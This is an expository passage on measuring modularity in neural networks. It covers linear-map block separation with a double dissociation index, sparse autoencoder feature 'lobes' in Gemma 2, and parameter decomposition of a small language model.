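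A rotation is not always enough. Suppose instead that $h_1 = a + 0.8b$ and $h_2 = 0.6b$. The next layer can still recover both numbers, because $h_1 - \tfrac43 h_2 = a$ and $h_2/0.6 = b$. Switching off unit 1 removes $a$ and leaves $b$ intact. But switching off unit 2 also changes the value the next layer recovers for $a$ to $a + 0.8b$. No other pair of perpendicular directions avoids this kind of error.

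An experimenter can solve this by converting the activations into $a$ and $b$, setting one of them to zero and converting back. The conversion stretches some directions more than others. Its condition number, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, is 3, whereas a rotation's is always 1. The condition number rises as the directions that carry $a$ and $b$ get closer to parallel.

### Three levels of separation

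Saha and colleagues use these three possibilities to define three levels of modularity. They multiply a layer's activations $\mathbf h$ by a square table $Q$ and divide the result into blocks:

$$Q\,\mathbf h = [\,\mathbf z_A,\ \mathbf z_B,\ \mathbf z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Block $\mathbf z_A$ is for one job, $\mathbf z_B$ is for the other, and the residual $\mathbf z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else, so $Q$ does not have to fit all of the layer's information into the blocks for the two jobs. At the unit level, $Q$ can only reorder the units. The orthogonal level also allows rotations, and the linear level allows any invertible map with a limited condition number, which includes everything allowed at the first two levels.

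For recurrent networks, they train $Q$ so that a simple readout from block A alone gives the right answers to task A, and likewise for B. They then set one block to zero at every time step, convert the result back into unit activations, and let the network continue. Training only requires each block to be sufficient for its own task, so they use the ablation to also test whether the network depends on the block.

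The double dissociation index summarises the result:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big)$$

Here $s_1$ is the accuracy that task 1 loses without its own block, and $c_1$ is the accuracy it loses without the other block. $s_2$ and $c_2$ are the same losses for task 2. The index compares the smaller of $s_1$ and $s_2$ with the larger of $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a strong effect in one half of a double dissociation cannot make up for a weak effect in the other.

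The first pair of tasks was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and to report the stronger of two stimuli.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level figures come from ranking units by fractional task variance. In tanh networks, a search for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. A random direction would count as correct 20% of the time, so removing a block would not normally lower accuracy by more than about 80 points, which makes an index of 0.47 a substantial separation. During training, Saha and colleagues saved the version of each map with the largest selective losses. The scores therefore describe the best separation they could find, although they measured it on new trials.

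In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy signals about motion and colour and had to output one or the other, depending on the context. A linear map separated the two tasks, with only 15 of the 256 dimensions in each block, but neither units nor rotations did.

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
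| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, which gives an index of 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the index could not be much higher than 0.37. Removing the residual lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both jobs, so both also rely on something outside their own blocks. The index does not count this shared part.

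Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal. It accounted for 77% of the signal's variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So a network may not depend on a direction even if an experimenter can easily read information from it.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

For image classifiers, Saha and colleagues asked whether content, such as the objects in a scene, is separate from style, such as texture and colour. They took 800 photographs and redrew each in 800 painting styles. They then trained $Q$ with a contrastive loss:

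$$\mathcal L_A = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(\mathbf z_A(x_i), \mathbf z_A(x_i^+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(\text{sim}(\mathbf z_A(x_i), \mathbf z_A(x_j^-))/\tau\big)}$$

If A is content, $x_i^+$ shows the same scene as image $x_i$ in another style, and the $x_j^-$ are other images. The function sim measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the content block puts versions of the same scene close together and other images further away. A second loss does the same for style.

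They tested the result on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles by finding each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the right style in the style block, divided by the same share in the content block. The content ratio is the equivalent for content, with the blocks swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results for Swin-Base, a transformer that classifies images.

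| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other classifiers showed a similar pattern, except the ResNet family, where even the linear map gave style ratios below 1.3. The blocks also correspond to known differences between brain areas. In recordings of people looking at photographs, the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content block better predicted activity in later areas associated with recognising objects.

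For language models, the blocks were for grammar and meaning. Each test sentence had paraphrases with the same meaning and other sentences with the same grammatical template. A score of 0.94 for grammar means that the meaning block finds a grammatical match only 6% as often as the grammar block does. The table gives scores for the single nearest neighbour. (The paper's main text attributes the Pythia results to GPT-2 XL, but its appendix lists the two models separately.)

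| Level | Pythia 410M: grammar | Pythia 410M: meaning | GPT-2 XL: grammar | GPT-2 XL: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Shared words could explain part of this. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words. They found few identical words at the same positions in sentences with the same template, but those in their printed example still share words such as "through", "their" and "when", so the grammar block might partly be detecting these words.

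The larger limitation is that the image and language tests only retrieve neighbours and do not ablate anything. They show that a layer's information can be sorted into two blocks, but not that the model uses the blocks for separate jobs. The motion direction is a reason for caution, since it predicted a lot but mattered little. Saha and colleagues propose behavioural tests as a next step, such as removing the content block to see whether a model can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects.

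### Could the map create the modules?

A flexible enough map could produce modules that the network does not have. Suppose a layer merely copies the pixels of an image. A map that can be any function could recognise the object and the style by itself and put the two answers in separate blocks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can align any algorithm perfectly with any deep neural network. In its experiments, alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and it generalised to new examples.

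Saha and colleagues allow only linear maps, which can scale and add activations but cannot, for example, multiply two of them. They ran controls to check that linear maps do not create the separations themselves. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26 in this test. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels of images lowered the ratios to about 1.

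The method also failed in cases where it should. The index was at most 0.052, even for the best linear map, when one task was the same as another with an added memory delay or an added requirement to ignore some of the stimuli. With images of digits in different styles, the method separated content from style, but not the exact content of an image from the digit it showed. No method should be able to separate those two, because the exact content determines the digit.

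These controls are good evidence that the maps depend on real structure in the activations, but they do not show that training produced it, because none of them used an untrained network. Motion and colour enter the network through separate inputs, so some of their separation may come from where the signals arrive. Similarly, a linear map might be able to distinguish photographs in different painting styles using only the pixels or the activations of a network with random weights. Running the same tests on untrained networks would show how much training adds.

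The limit on stretching was also loose for some image maps, which had condition numbers around 10,000. In the two-unit example, a condition number that high would put the directions carrying $a$ and $b$ only about 0.01 degrees apart, so a tiny amount of noise could mix the jobs again. Saha and colleagues report that separation succeeded across a wide range of condition numbers, so their conclusions do not depend on these extreme cases.

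Finally, the experimenter chooses the jobs beforehand, and the method handles only two at a time. A high index shows that the network separates those two jobs, but it might also separate another pair, and the method cannot identify which jobs best describe the network. Methods that replace units with smaller learned parts do not require the experimenter to choose jobs in advance.

### Clusters of features that fire together

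Sparse autoencoder features, each with its own direction in a layer's activity, are one such replacement. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for modules among 16,000 features from a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They divided 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each block.

They compared several measures of how often two features fire together, including the phi coefficient:

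$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does. Suppose two features each fire in 20 of 100 blocks. If they fire together in four blocks, as expected by chance, $\phi$ is 0. If they fire together in ten, $\phi$ is 0.375.

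Spectral clustering into two groups separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. With three groups, the English features split mainly into those for short messages and dialogue and those for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain.

They then tested whether features that fire together also have similar directions. The agreement between clusters based on firing and clusters based on direction was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction was 74 standard deviations more accurate than one given random directions. With so many features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance, so these figures show that the relationship exists but don't measure its strength.

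A module in this sense is a group of features that tend to appear in the same passages. This definition reflects only upstream similarity, and Li and colleagues did not ablate the lobes. Because a block of 256 tokens can contain several sentences, the lobes may correspond to kinds of document more than to abilities. However, Han and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues found through ablation that code and mathematics depend on some of the same units, which agrees with their grouping here.

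The result also depends on which features are clustered. A feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, so there is no fixed list to cluster. Li and colleagues question whether single features are the right scale of analysis, since groups of features can also be meaningful.

### Components of the weights

Features describe a layer's activity rather than the weights that produce it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the basic argument for studying the weights directly: if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, researchers should look for them there. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them.

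In the two-unit example, the weights that turn $a$ and $b$ into $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be split like this:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component handles $a$ and the second handles $b$. On inputs where $b$ is zero, removing the second component changes nothing. Splitting the table by rows instead would give one component per unit, but then almost every input would need both. If many inputs involve only one of the two numbers, the requirement to use few components favours having one component per number.

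The earliest of these methods used components as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced smaller components, called subcomponents, and tested them on toy networks with known mechanisms. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which detects one direction in the incoming activity and writes one direction in the outgoing activity.

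Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They want the components to meet four conditions:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- The network still gives the same output if any combination of the unneeded ones is weakened or removed.
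- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third condition is stricter than removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so an auxiliary network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token, and the program searches for the combination of permitted removals that damages the output most. Training then adjusts the subcomponents so that these removals do less damage.

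The result had about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1%, at each token. The model's loss was 2.72 with all of them in place, compared with 2.71 for the original, and 2.94 with only the needed ones. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents were only moderately robust. Harmful removals found by a 20-step search changed the outputs somewhat, but those found by a 160-step search changed them about 30 times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

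They call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and they assume typical networks are modular in this sense. The training then rewards using few parts per input. The 2.1% figure therefore measures how sparse a description the method could find, with some loss of accuracy, and does not independently test whether the model is modular.

The subcomponents often cross the boundaries that designers build into a network. In the attention layers, they typically span several heads. Most respond to coherent kinds of input, but some seem to take part in two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because they could understand most subcomponents individually. How 10,000 subcomponents form larger modules therefore remains mostly unknown.

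These subcomponents have also passed a practical test, unlike most clusters of units. Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts words about emotions. This is only a proof of concept in a small model, but Parnas wanted modules to make such local changes possible.
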